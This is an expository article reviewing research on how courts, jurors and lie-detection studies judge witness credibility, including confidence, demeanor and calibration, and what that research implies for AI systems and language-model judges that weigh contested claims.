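# Witness credibility research and its lessons for AI systems that judge claims

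## How courts judge witnesses, and what an automated adjudicator is

Witness credibility research studies how people decide whether to believe testimony, and how often they decide correctly. Most of it comes from psychologists and legal scholars, and it concerns courts, where someone must often decide what happened by choosing between conflicting accounts. The fact-finder is the judge, jury, arbitrator or machine that makes this choice. Machine fact-finders are recent. An automated adjudicator is an AI system that decides, or recommends, which of several contested claims to accept. A language-model judge is a large language model with the narrower job of scoring claims or answers, or choosing between them.

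Courts and machines both face disputes like the one in *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985, reproduced by FindLaw). In 1975, a committee of four men and one woman interviewed eight applicants for the job of recreation director in Bessemer City, North Carolina. The only woman who applied, a 39-year-old schoolteacher, lost to a 24-year-old man and sued for sex discrimination. Part of her case depended on whether the committee had asked only her how her spouse felt about the job. Auddie Boone, the committee's only woman, testified that nobody had asked the other candidates such a question, but one of the men testified that every candidate had faced similar questions. The United States Supreme Court observed that neither account was implausible on its face and that no reliable outside evidence contradicted either.

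The trial judge believed Mrs. Boone. She had admitted making a "comment" to the winning candidate about his new bride's reaction, which the judge took as a joke. An appeals court read the transcript, took the comment as proof that the men had faced the question too, and reversed his decision. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge. The justices conceded that nobody could tell from the paper record whether he was right, but said that Mrs. Boone's tone of voice might have settled the matter for those who heard it.

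If a language model is given the same transcript and asked whether the committee questioned the men about their wives, it must do the trial judge's job with only the materials the appeals court had. It has to choose between two statements that cannot both be true, without a document to check them against and without hearing the witnesses' tone of voice.

### Four ways testimony can fail

A fact-finder who accepts Mrs. Boone's account relies on a chain of inferences. In *Triangulating Hearsay*, Tribe (1974) drew this chain as a triangle whose corners are the statement, the speaker's belief and the event. The inference from statement to belief can go wrong because the words may not mean what they seem to mean (unclear narration) or because the speaker may not believe them (insincerity). The inference from belief to event can go wrong because the speaker may have perceived the event badly or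 remembered it badly.

All four possibilities arise in the Bessemer City testimony. The comment about the bride is a problem of narration. The men on the committee were accused of bias, which gave them a motive to distort the truth. Anyone in the room could have missed a question. As for memory, Justice Powell pointed out in a separate opinion that the witnesses' recollections were stale because the federal agency that received the complaint had taken no action for five years.

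Not all lawyers treat sincerity as a fourth factor in evaluating testimony. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence listed perception, memory and narration, and regarded sincerity as merely an aspect of those three, in notes that appear in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). Keeping sincerity separate is useful in practice, though, because the threat of a perjury charge may deter lying but does not prevent honest mistakes.

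Confidence (how sure a source says or shows it is) and demeanor (how a witness looks and sounds while testifying, as distinct from what they say) are more informative about some of these failures than others. A witness's confidence is their own judgment of how well their belief matches the event. It can be informative about perception and memory if people have some sense of how well they saw and remember. It is a poor guide to sincerity, because a liar can also claim certainty. It also indicates little about narration, since a witness may be sure of a statement that listeners misunderstand.

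Demeanor could in principle help a court infer what a witness believes from what the witness says. An ironic tone can clarify an ambiguous remark, and hesitation might reveal a lie, although lie-detection tests give reason to doubt that it does. *Demeanor* (Wellborn, 1991) distinguishes demeanor as a sign that a witness is willing to tell the truth from demeanor as a sign that the witness is able to know it, and notes that courts and lawyers have paid attention mainly to willingness. But a sincere witness with a bad memory looks honest because he or she is not lying. One of the jury directions described in *Evaluating witness testimony* therefore warns that a witness who is honest and convinced may still be wrong.

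The triangle assumes that the speaker has beliefs, which may not be true of a language model. Tribe addressed a similar problem in a footnote, where he wrote that a strict behaviorist might ignore belief and ask only how often the event is present when someone makes the statement. Even then, facts about the speaker's use of language, eyesight and tendency to lie could raise or lower that frequency. One can likewise ask whether a model misread a document, lost a detail from earlier in a long text, worded its answer ambiguously or gave an answer that conflicts with its own information, without deciding whether it believes anything.

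### Demeanor in jury instructions and on appeal

Jurors in the United States receive fairly loose guidance on whom to believe. The Ninth Circuit's *1.14 Credibility of Witnesses*, a model instruction for federal trials in the western states, has eight items. Some correspond directly to the testimonial failures: the witness's opportunity to see or hear the events, the witness's memory, and any bias or interest in the outcome. Others concern how well the testimony fits the other evidence. The third item is "the witness's manner while testifying", but the instruction doesn't specify which manners should count for or against a witness. Trial judges have some latitude in using the instruction, since the Ninth Circuit does not adopt its model instructions as definitive.

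Similar language is common elsewhere. Welty points out in *Human Lie Detectors* that North Carolina's pattern instruction mentions a witness's "manner and appearance". According to *Handle with care*, standard directions in Scotland tell jurors that they can look at body language, while guidance for judges in England and Wales suggests advising jurors not to take so many notes that they fail to observe the witness.

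Other authorities are more wary of demeanor. *Instructing the Jury on the Limits of Demeanor Evidence* (2017), a commentary on Canadian practice, recommends that judges generally warn juries that impressions based on demeanor are fallible. Lord Bingham, a former Lord Chief Justice of England, listed five methods of appraising a witness, putting consistency with agreed or clearly proven facts first and demeanor last, according to *The Importance of Contemporary Documents*, by the London barristers' chambers 33 Bedford Row. Jurors seldom get expert help in judging credibility. The Supreme Court of Canada's reason, quoted by Denault (2020) in *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception*, is that credibility lies well within the experience of judges and juries.

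Belief in demeanor also affects appeals. Under the federal rule that governed the Bessemer City case, an appeals court could set aside a trial judge's finding of fact only if it was "clearly erroneous", meaning that the reviewing judges were firmly convinced that the trial judge had made a mistake. If two readings of the evidence were both plausible, the trial judge's reading stood. The US Supreme Court required even greater deference for findings about credibility, reasoning that only the trial judge had observed the witness's demeanor and heard the tone of voice. British law has a similar tradition. In the speech *Would you believe it?*, Leggatt (2022), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, quoted Lord Sumner's view that appeal judges who have not seen the witnesses are in a "permanent position of disadvantage". Leggatt said demeanor was the primary reason courts have historically given for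 their reluctance to interfere, and argued that scientific research has shown the underlying assumption to be false.

Judges get little feedback on how they assess credibility. In some courts they don't have to mention the nonverbal cues that swayed them, and appeal courts rarely review credibility assessments. Denault warns that a judge who mistakes nervousness for dishonesty could therefore go a whole career without learning of the mistake.

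Besides demeanor, the Supreme Court's reasons for deference included trial judges' experience in finding facts, the burden of doing the work twice, and the unfairness of making the parties persuade three more judges. Wellborn accepted arguments of this kind and would keep the clearly-erroneous test, but he rejected using demeanor to uphold a finding that the words on the record show to be wrong.

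Suppose one model decides a dispute from written statements, and a second model or a person reviews the decision using the same statements. Both have seen the same evidence, so demeanor gives the reviewer no reason to defer to the first decision. Any deference would have to be justified by expertise, finality or cost, and cost is a weak reason when a second reading is cheap.

### Cross-examination, burdens of proof and corroboration

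Courts rely on cross-examination as well as the fact-finder's judgment. The opposing side questions a witness to expose errors and lies that a one-sided account would hide. The drafters of the federal evidence rules counted cross-examination among three ideal conditions for testimony, along with the oath and the witness's presence before the fact-finder, though they described faith in its power as a "belief, or perhaps hope".

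The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short, so a fact-finder doesn't have to guess when two accounts are equally well supported. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the fact-finder accepts a claim. A jury instruction from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the standard as proof beyond a reasonable doubt for criminal trials and "more likely to be true than not true" for an ordinary civil claim. With a higher standard, the fact-finder accepts fewer false claims but rejects more true ones.

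Corroboration is support for a claim from a source independent of the one that made it. It protects against mistakes that nobody could detect by studying the original source alone. Demanding corroboration can also lead to mistakes. EIN's *MAH (Egypt) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2023) summarizes an appeal in a case where a British tribunal had disbelieved an Egyptian asylum seeker because it thought he could and should have done more to find supporting evidence.

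### Three settings for AI

Whether findings about human witnesses and jurors apply to AI depends on who makes the claims and who judges them.

An AI may judge people's claims, for instance when it reads a buyer's and a seller's accounts of a parcel that never arrived. People making such claims forget, misperceive and lie much as witnesses do in court, so research on the reliability of witnesses applies to them. Research on jurors may not apply to the AI, which might give a confident tone more or less weight than a juror would, and only tests on models can show which.

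An AI may instead judge another model's claims, as when a language model compares two chatbots' answers to a question about a long report. Courtroom research can suggest hypotheses for this case, but they have to be tested on models because neither the source nor the fact-finder is human.

A person may also judge claims made by models, in which case the models are the witnesses and there is no automated adjudicator. The person could well have the same weaknesses as a juror, but the signs that jurors look for in a human witness may mean nothing when they come from a model.

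Researchers have designed two procedures for judging claims made by AI models. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. In a consultancy, one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. The judge can be a person or another model. In both procedures, the judge's decision may depend on who argues a side rather than on the case, and the extent to which it does is called persuadability.

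### Sensitivity, skepticism and calibration

A safeguard can change how much a fact-finder believes witnesses without helping the fact-finder tell strong evidence from weak. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three possible effects of expert testimony about eyewitnesses: no effect, more skepticism, or more sensitivity. Skepticism means believing all evidence less, whether it is strong or weak. Sensitivity is the ability to believe strong evidence more than weak evidence.

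Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) tested a New Jersey jury instruction about memory and lineups in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*. They showed 335 mock jurors (research participants who read or watch a simulated trial and give a verdict) a filmed murder trial that hinged on one eyewitness. The police had run the lineup properly in some versions and badly in others, which made the identification strong or weak. After a standard instruction, 26 percent of the jurors convicted on the strong identification and 23 percent on the weak one. After the longer New Jersey instruction, 12 percent convicted on the strong identification and 9 percent on the weak one. The jurors became more skeptical, since convictions fell by 14 percentage points in both versions, but the gap between strong and weak stayed at 3 points. If the instruction had improved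 their sensitivity, the gap would have widened, for example to 26 percent against 9. Skepticism alone protects some innocent defendants, but it also lets some guilty ones go.

Sensitivity is easier to interpret when researchers have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened. Helm and Chen (2025) had it in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context* because their witnesses had watched a staged video of a laptop theft. Each of 487 participants then viewed two correct and two false identifications from a lineup. They believed 78 percent of the correct identifications and 37 percent of the false ones, a gap of 41 points. Overall, they accepted more than 57 percent of the identifications when only 50 percent were correct, which is a mild truth bias, a tendency to judge statements true more often than they are.

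Calibration, which describes the source rather than the fact-finder, is the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated witness who claims to be 70 percent sure is right 70 percent of the time. Helm and Chen cite averages from 15 studies of eyewitnesses under good lineup conditions. Witnesses who were at most 20 percent confident were right about 65 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to about 80 percent at 50 to 60 percent confidence, and to over 95 percent at 90 percent confidence or more. The hesitant witnesses badly underrated themselves, but their confidence was still useful because accuracy rose with it. Conversely, a source that says it is "80 percent sure" of every answer, and is right on 80 percent of them, is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint as to which answers are wrong.

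### What each kind of evidence can show

Mock-juror experiments can isolate causes because researchers change one feature of a trial and hold the rest constant. But a scripted case like the New Jersey one involves no real crime, so no verdict is true or false. Lie-detection tests have ground truth but leave out much of a trial, including the elements Wellborn named: the surrounding evidence, cross-examination, jury deliberation and the rehearsal of witnesses. Records of real cases include all of these but usually lack ground truth, except where an error has come to light. Helm and Chen cite figures showing that 995 of the 3,676 exonerations in the American national registry by May 2025 involved a mistaken identification, but a count of known errors does not give the rate of error among all identifications. Probability analysis can show what a fact-finder ought to conclude if, say, two witnesses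 are independent, but it cannot show that they are. Mathematical proofs about debate between AI systems likewise hold only for judges and debaters that fit their assumptions. Researchers can test language models thousands of times on questions with known answers, but a finding about one model or prompt wording may not hold for another.

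## Mock-juror experiments on confidence and manner of speaking

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how much a witness's confidence sways mock jurors. In a typical experiment, some mock jurors get testimony from an eyewitness who says she is certain, others get the same testimony from one who admits some doubt, and the researchers compare the verdicts. Slane and Dodson (2022), in *Eyewitness confidence and mock juror decisions of guilt*, pooled 35 such studies from 20 published papers and seven theses. Confident witnesses were more persuasive, as measured by verdicts, ratings of guilt and belief in the identification.

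The effects were modest. Slane and Dodson reported Hedges' g values from 0.21 to 0.36. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group vary. If confidence made no difference, a randomly chosen juror who heard the confident witness would lean further toward guilt than a randomly chosen juror who heard the doubtful witness 50 percent of the time. With a g of 0.21, this would happen about 56 percent of the time, and with a g of 0.36, about 60 percent.

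Slane and Dodson predicted that confidence expressed at trial would sway jurors more than confidence expressed at the lineup, and that a number would sway them more than words, but they found neither effect. A witness who says "I'm positive" apparently persuades jurors about as well as one who gives a percentage, which seems harmless. It is more troubling that jurors responded no differently to confidence at the lineup and at trial, because confidence at the lineup is much better evidence of whether the witness is right.

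### What jurors overlooked in the early experiments

The concern that jurors rely too heavily on confidence goes back to an experiment by Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson (1979), who staged a theft so that they knew which witnesses were right. *Stimulus Material Format Effects on Juror Sensitivity to Eyewitness Accuracy Factors* (Hicks, 2017) describes the design. Groups of three people watched a woman steal a calculator during the 75 seconds she was in the room, and then tried to pick her out from photographs. Twenty-four witnesses who had picked correctly and 18 who had picked wrongly testified under cross-examination, each before a different group of three to six mock jurors. The correlation between the jurors' judgments and the witnesses' actual accuracy was 0.08, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

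Luus and Wells (1994), in *Eyewitness identification confidence*, report that jurors' perception of a witness's confidence accounted for 50 percent of the variance in their judgments of her accuracy. This relation is much stronger than the one in Slane and Dodson's meta-analysis. It may exaggerate the influence of confidence, though, because the jurors rated the witness's confidence themselves, and those who already believed her may have remembered her as sounding surer. Penrod and Cutler (1989), in *Eyewitness Expert Testimony and Jury Decisionmaking*, write that early experiments seldom varied more than one or two features of the evidence, so those features could account for much of the disagreement among jurors.

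Other experiments gave lower figures. Whitley and Greenberg (1986), in *Role of Eyewitness Confidence in Juror Perceptions of Credibility*, showed 274 students a videotape of a store employee testifying about an armed robbery. Across three experiments, confidence explained 7 percent of the variance in her credibility. Her confidence seemed to persuade people only on points where no one questioned whether she could have seen what she described.

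Lindsay, Wells and Rumpel (1981) staged the theft again, this time varying how well the witnesses could see the thief. According to Hicks, 33 percent of the witnesses' identifications were correct when the thief appeared for 12 seconds in a knit cap, and 74 percent were correct when the thief appeared for 20 seconds with no hat. Mock jurors believed 62 percent of the witnesses who had the poor view and 77 percent of those who had the good view. Belief roughly matched accuracy for witnesses with the good view, but jurors adjusted far too little for the poor view, believing those witnesses almost twice as often as the witnesses were correct.

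Penrod and Cutler wanted to know which details jurors use when a trial offers many of them. With their colleagues they filmed a 45-minute trial for the armed robbery of a liquor store, with practicing lawyers playing the attorneys. The main evidence was the store clerk's identification of the defendant. Ten details came in two versions each:

- The robber wore a knit cap over his hair or no hat.
- He pointed a handgun at the clerk or kept it hidden.
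- He threatened and manhandled her, or calmly asked for the money.
- She identified him two days or 14 days later.
- She had or had not searched through police mugshots in between.
- The police did or did not tell her that she could reject the whole lineup.
- The lineup had six people or 12.
- Several people in it resembled the robber, or few did.
- She did or did not hear them speak.
- She was 80 percent or 100 percent confident.

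The researchers combined these into 64 versions of the trial and showed them to 321 undergraduates and 129 experienced jurors. When the clerk was 100 percent confident, 51 percent of participants convicted, compared with 37 percent when she was 80 percent confident. That difference is equivalent to a g of about 0.3, within Slane and Dodson's range. Across the whole sample, none of the other nine details had a substantial or statistically significant effect on verdicts.

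The jurors recalled the conditions of the robbery with over 90 percent accuracy, and both lawyers had stressed the details that the experiment varied in their closing arguments. The jurors also did not seem to assume that the clerk had already allowed for the conditions when she stated her confidence. Penrod and Cutler asked them how likely an average person, rather than this clerk, would be to make a correct identification in the same circumstances, and the answers still did not vary with the hat, the gun or the delay. The gun was the only detail that swayed the experienced jurors' verdicts, and it swayed them in the wrong direction. A visible weapon tends to draw a witness's attention away from the robber's face, but 46 percent of these jurors convicted when the gun was visible, compared with 30 percent when it was hidden.

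A much larger experiment later had similar results. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, Garrett and colleagues (2020) showed videos of eyewitness testimony to 1,684 people chosen to represent the US population. Of the seven factors they varied, confidence had the most influence, particularly confidence expressed in the courtroom.

### What a witness's confidence is worth

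Relying on confidence is a mistake only if confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and psychologists have changed their minds about whether it is. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cited a review in which 18 of 31 studies had found no significant correlation between the two. On that evidence, Penrod and Cutler's jurors had relied on an almost useless cue and ignored nearly all the useful ones. Smith and colleagues contrasted the review with surveys in which 56 percent of jurors, 73 percent of police officers and 75 percent of prosecutors thought that confident witnesses were more accurate.

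Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that correlations had hidden a strong relationship between the two. They obtained the raw data from three of the older experiments, in which the average correlation was only 0.37. Yet witnesses with the lowest confidence were right 61 percent of the time, and those with the highest were right 97 percent of the time. A correlation can be low despite such a gap because each identification is either right or wrong, and because many witnesses report middling confidence, where both outcomes are common.

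Across 15 later studies, the two figures averaged 64 and 97 percent, in line with those that Helm and Chen cite. These averages depend on what counts as a mistake. A proper lineup contains one suspect and several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. Picking a filler is an error, but it won't lead to anyone being prosecuted, so Wixted and Wells counted only identifications of suspects.

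Suppose that 90 very confident witnesses pick the culprit from six-person lineups that include him, and that 18 equally confident witnesses pick someone from an equal number of lineups that don't. If the lineups are fair, about three of those 18 will pick the innocent suspect. Of the 93 confident identifications of a suspect, 90, or 97 percent, are then correct. If picks of fillers (lineup members who aren't suspects) counted as errors, the figure would be 90 out of 108, or 83 percent.

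The figures also depend on how often the culprit is in the lineup. Most of the experiments included him half the time, so witnesses who guessed at random would have been right about half the times they picked a suspect. The least confident witnesses, at 64 percent, did not do much better than that. Wixted and Wells note that real police lineups may contain the culprit less often. If he were present in only a quarter of them and witnesses otherwise behaved the same, the 97 percent would fall to about 92.

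High confidence is a good guide to accuracy only if the police test the witness's memory properly. Wixted and Wells list five requirements. The lineup should have only one suspect, who should not stand out. The police should warn the witness that the offender may be absent. The officer running the lineup should not know who the suspect is, and should record the witness's confidence immediately. In one experiment they reanalyzed, the culprit had a distinctive feature such as a black eye. When the suspect was the only person in the lineup with that feature, the most confident witnesses were right about 66 percent of the time. When everyone had it, or when the researchers covered it up on every face, the figure was about 86 percent, though Wixted and Wells could not explain why even that was lower than usual. Identifications made with low confidence are prone to error even when the lineup is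 fair.

By the time of a trial, other influences may have changed the witness's confidence. If an officer says "Good, you identified the suspect", a witness who picked the wrong person becomes about one standard deviation more confident on average, according to a meta-analysis that Wixted and Wells cite. Witnesses who picked the right person gain less, so the comment narrows the difference in confidence between the two groups. Preparing for cross-examination can also raise confidence, presumably because going over an event makes the memory more vivid, even if it is wrong. Wrongful convictions have repeatedly involved witnesses whose confidence grew in this way before trial.

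A witness at trial cannot reliably report how sure she felt at the lineup, because feedback changes what witnesses remember about their earlier confidence. It also changes their reports of how good a view they had and how closely they were paying attention. Only a record from the time of the lineup can show how sure she was. An automated adjudicator given only a trial transcript will have the later, less reliable statement of confidence, however well it reasons.

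BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a recent survey of memory experts in which 90 percent agreed that confidence can indicate accuracy if the police follow best practice and ask the witness immediately. Elizabeth Loftus, whose experiments established how easily misleading information alters memory, thinks that Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. Critics also point out that laboratory volunteers have uncontaminated memories, whereas a real witness may have talked to other witnesses or read speculation online before seeing a lineup.

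The courts have been slower to change. New Jersey instructs jurors that "eyewitness confidence is generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy", an instruction that made mock jurors more skeptical in a study by Papailiou and colleagues. Wixted and Wells think this is true of flawed lineups but not of good ones. They also think the instruction could endanger innocent defendants, because jurors who disregard confidence will also disregard early signs of uncertainty, such as a witness saying "I think it's him".

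### Early and late confidence have the same effect on jurors

Jurors who understood all this would give a lot of weight to confidence at the lineup and little to confidence in court. *High eyewitness confidence is always compelling* describes a direct test in which mock jurors read a trial transcript. The eyewitness expressed high or low confidence at the lineup, in court or on both occasions, and in some versions her two statements conflicted. Mock jurors convicted more often when she expressed high confidence, regardless of when she expressed it or whether she was consistent. Garrett and colleagues' participants also gave weight to courtroom confidence, whatever the witness said about her confidence at the lineup.

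The order of questions can also affect how mock jurors judge a witness. The Psychonomic Society's *The dark side of easy questions* reports an experiment by Michael and Garry in which a witness either started out confident and became less so, or the reverse. Mock jurors thought the witness who started out confident had answered more questions correctly, and their estimates for the two witnesses differed by more than 10 percent. A lawyer could produce this effect by asking the easy questions first.

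So jurors are reasonable to treat confidence as a clue, but they don't seem to know when it is reliable. They are sensitive to how much confidence a witness expresses but not to where it came from.

### When confidence backfires

Jurors do not always defer to the more confident witness. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested what happens when a witness turns out to be wrong. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, reports that 48 students read one of four versions of a trial about a campus theft, in which the key witness was either certain or unsure. In half the versions, the witness said the thief had left the room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said he had.

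Mock jurors found the certain witness more credible when the testimony did not include the error, as in other experiments, but found the unsure witness more credible when it did. They were as likely to return a guilty verdict after hearing the unsure witness who made a mistake as after hearing the certain witness who made none.

In a second experiment, 103 participants compared two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Both witnesses were sure about the accident, but one was less sure of what she had done earlier that day. Participants at first found the fully confident witness more credible. Then they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they did earlier that day. Jarrett writes that participants then found the less confident witness more credible, while Lebensfeld (2022), in *Do Evaluators of Eyewitness Evidence Believe Highly Confident Eyewitnesses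 Are Poorly Calibrated*, writes that they found the two about equally credible. On either account, the confident witness lost her advantage even though both had made the same mistake.

The researchers' explanation is that people judge a source's calibration. A witness who is wrong about something she was unsure of has shown that her doubts can be well founded, so listeners have more reason to trust her when she is sure. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this idea further in 2008. In one version, the less confident witness was badly calibrated, because she was wrong about the detail she was sure of and right about the one she doubted. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone could explain whom participants believed. In another experiment, a confident witness misidentified a passenger in one of the cars and lost credibility. She regained it when participants learned that the passenger had an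 identical twin, which made her mistake reasonable.

These experiments show that people can correct for overconfidence when they know a witness has made an error. Real jurors seldom know this, because the parties are usually arguing about whether the testimony is true. The experimenters told participants which details were false, but in court someone has to expose the error and persuade the jury that it is one. A fact-finder with a long record of a source's past answers would be better placed, because it could adjust the source's stated confidence based on how accurate those answers were.

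Jurors may also discount confidence when they hear that the witness had a poor view. Lebensfeld describes three studies she ran with Laura Smalarz, in which participants read short descriptions of crimes. Some versions mentioned poor lighting, distance, a drunk witness or a disguised culprit. These details lowered belief in all the witnesses, but belief in highly confident witnesses fell more than belief in moderately confident ones, until participants believed both about equally. Jury instructions saying that confident witnesses are reliable even after a poor view did not remove the effect, and expert testimony making the same point only weakened it.

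Lebensfeld suspected that participants thought the confident witnesses were badly calibrated, since nobody should be certain about a face seen in the dark. Her own experiment reproduced the pattern but did not support this explanation, possibly because her attempt to change how well calibrated the witnesses seemed had failed. The reason for the discounting is still unclear.

Whether the discounting is a mistake is also debatable. Lebensfeld cites researchers who argue that a highly confident identification from a proper lineup is likely to be accurate even after a poor view. A witness who saw little will usually be less confident, so confidence already reflects the viewing conditions. If that is right, her participants trusted the confident witnesses too little, and Penrod and Cutler's jurors had more reason to ignore the knit cap than it seemed. The argument does not justify their ignoring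 the lineup, though. In half of the trials, few of the lineup members resembled the robber, and high confidence is untrustworthy when the lineup is unfair.

### Speech style and credentials

Witnesses also convey confidence without stating it. Erickson, Lind and colleagues (1978), in *Speech Style and Impression Formation in a Court Setting*, studied a manner of speaking they called powerless. They concluded from trial recordings that people with little social standing in court used more hedges ("I think", "kind of"), hesitations ("uh", "you know"), intensifiers ("very", "really") and questioning intonation. They then wrote two versions of one witness's testimony that gave the same facts, one with many of these features and one with few. Undergraduates generally found the witness more credible when they heard or read the version with few.

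The effect did not depend on hearing a voice, because written testimony has many of the same features as speech. The effect is therefore relevant to language models, which typically receive statements as text, though they may not rate hedged answers as less credible the way people do.

Some of these features may be informative. A witness who says "I think it was twenty minutes" may be less sure than one who says "twenty minutes", and Wixted and Wells's evidence suggests that listeners should take that difference into account if the statement is an early one. But saying "you know" a lot is not an admission of a bad memory. If people in a weak social position habitually speak this way, a fact-finder who treats the style as a sign of doubt will believe them less often than others whose memories are no better. Calibration is a partial remedy, because a hedge is more informative when the speaker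 does not hedge everything.

Credentials can play a similar role for expert witnesses. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped civil trial in which two scientists testified about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have caused the plaintiff's illness. They varied the strength of an expert's credentials and the complexity of the testimony. Stronger credentials made the expert more persuasive when the testimony was complex, but they made little difference when it was simpler, and jurors then relied mainly on what the expert said.

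Cooper and his colleagues had predicted this from research on persuasion, which suggests that people rely on surface cues when they cannot evaluate an argument. Credentials are a reasonable cue, since a better-qualified expert may well be right more often. But both sides in a lawsuit can hire impressive experts, and jurors who then decide by credentials are no longer judging the science.

Whitley and Greenberg's result fits the same idea, because confidence mattered in their experiments only when the witness's ability to see was not in question. MacCoun and colleagues similarly propose that people rely on confidence when they have nothing better. Penrod and Cutler's experiment is hard to reconcile with this, because their jurors had better information, remembered it and heard two lawyers emphasize it, but still relied on confidence. The jurors may have known the facts without knowing what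 those facts implied about memory.

### How far the experiments apply to real trials

Results may differ partly because of how researchers present the trial. Hicks combined 21 comparisons in which mock jurors judged eyewitnesses under good and poor witnessing conditions. The average correlation between those conditions and the jurors' judgments was 0.24 when participants read the testimony and 0.08 when they watched it on video. This may help explain why Lebensfeld's readers took a disguise into account and Penrod and Cutler's viewers did not.

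The length of the trial material may also matter. Hicks describes experiments by Kennedy and Haygood (1992) in which an eyewitness turned out to have poor eyesight and not to have been wearing glasses. In a long transcript, this information reduced convictions from 42 to 19 percent. The drop was larger in a summary of the same case, from 52 to 23 percent, perhaps because the summary had less other material to distract readers.

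Hicks then tested the effect of format by presenting one case as a video, an audio recording, a full transcript or a summary. Participants in every group noticed and remembered the witness's viewing conditions and understood how they affected accuracy, but the groups differed in how much they applied that understanding to their verdicts. Since real jurors watch witnesses testify, experiments with written trials probably overstate how well juries use information about viewing conditions.

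Many of these studies used students as mock jurors, which seems to limit the findings less than one might expect. In Penrod and Cutler's research, undergraduates and experienced jurors convicted at similar rates and gave confidence about the same weight, though they differed in how they treated the evidence about the weapon and the mugshots. Garrett and colleagues found that people in a nationally representative sample also relied on confidence.

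The experiments' modest effects are harder to interpret because participants generally gave their verdicts alone, without deliberating. The 14-point difference that Penrod and Cutler found could grow in a jury. If twelve people decide independently and each has a 37 percent chance of favoring conviction, at least seven will favor it in about 11 percent of juries. If each has a 51 percent chance, the figure is about 41 percent. To the extent that juries follow their initial majority, a small effect on individuals could change many verdicts in close cases. Deliberation could also reduce the effect, for example if one juror reminds the others that the robber was wearing a hat.

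## Lie-detection tests of people and of software

Most witnesses in the mock-juror experiments were honest people who might have been mistaken. Psychologists have studied lying with a different test, in which some participants, the senders, make true and false statements. A sender might describe someone she dislikes as though she liked him. Other participants, who have never met the senders, watch, hear or read the statements and say which are lies. The researchers know which statements are lies, so the test has ground truth. Half of the statements are usually lies, so a participant who guesses will be right about 50 percent of the time.

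In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Bond and DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 participants, none of whom had training, a polygraph or any other aid. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements that lasted just under a minute each. On average, people classified 54 percent of the statements correctly. They showed a truth bias, recognizing 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies.

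A small edge over chance can still be a respectable psychological effect. Truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Bond and DePaulo note is larger than 60 percent of the effects that social psychologists study. But a court needs correct decisions, and 54 percent accuracy gives only four more of them per hundred than a coin toss would.

Accuracy hardly varies between groups. The best group in the review averaged 73 percent and the worst 31 percent, but the extreme scores came from small studies, where luck matters more. After allowing for luck, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the standard deviation between studies was only 4.5 percentage points. Groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more truths, so they differed mainly in how skeptical they were rather than in how well they could tell lies from truths.

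Professional experience made little difference to accuracy. In 19 studies, professionals such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors judged the same statements as ordinary people and did no better. Across all the studies, the professionals believed somewhat fewer statements and were right slightly more often, but this advantage disappeared when Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the studies.

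Evidence is mixed on the objection that laboratory lies are trivial and that a liar with a lot to lose would be easier to catch. In experiments that varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, lies were slightly easier to detect when the speakers were motivated, but a comparison across the whole literature showed no such advantage. Motivation did make speakers look less honest. People who saw only silent video believed 54 percent of statements by unmotivated speakers and 47 percent of those by motivated ones. An honest witness whose freedom or livelihood depends on the verdict may therefore look dishonest.

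Suspicious questioning can have the same effect. Wellborn describes experiments in which a suspicious interviewer made honest people tense, and observers then thought they were lying. Psychologists call this mistake the Othello error, after the Shakespeare character who takes his wife's distress at a false accusation as a sign of guilt.

### Why demeanor is a poor guide to lying

People could do badly at this test because they look for the wrong signs or because liars give off few useful ones. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tried to separate the two explanations. Using results on 66 cues from 153 groups of senders, they calculated how strongly each cue correlated with observers' judgments that a sender was lying. They then compared these correlations with those an earlier review had found between the same cues and actual lying. The table gives five examples. A minus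 sign means that senders who showed less of the cue seemed more deceptive, or that liars showed less of it.

| Cue | Correlation with seeming to lie | Correlation with actually lying |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Plausibility of the story | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Uncertain-sounding voice | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Nervousness | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

When researchers surveyed people in 58 countries about how to recognize a liar, the most common answer in 51 of them was about the eyes. Eye contact is unrelated to lying, and it had little influence on whom observers disbelieved. They were much more likely to disbelieve people who seemed incompetent or whose stories sounded implausible. People evidently don't know which cues they use, so a judge's explanation of why a witness seemed dishonest may be inaccurate.

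Observers mostly used the right cues, but those cues carried little information. On average, a cue's correlation with seeming to lie was about 0.25, while its correlation with lying was about 0.09. Hartwig and Bond expressed the whole process as a multiplication:

accuracy = information in the cues × consistency of the observers × match between the two

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

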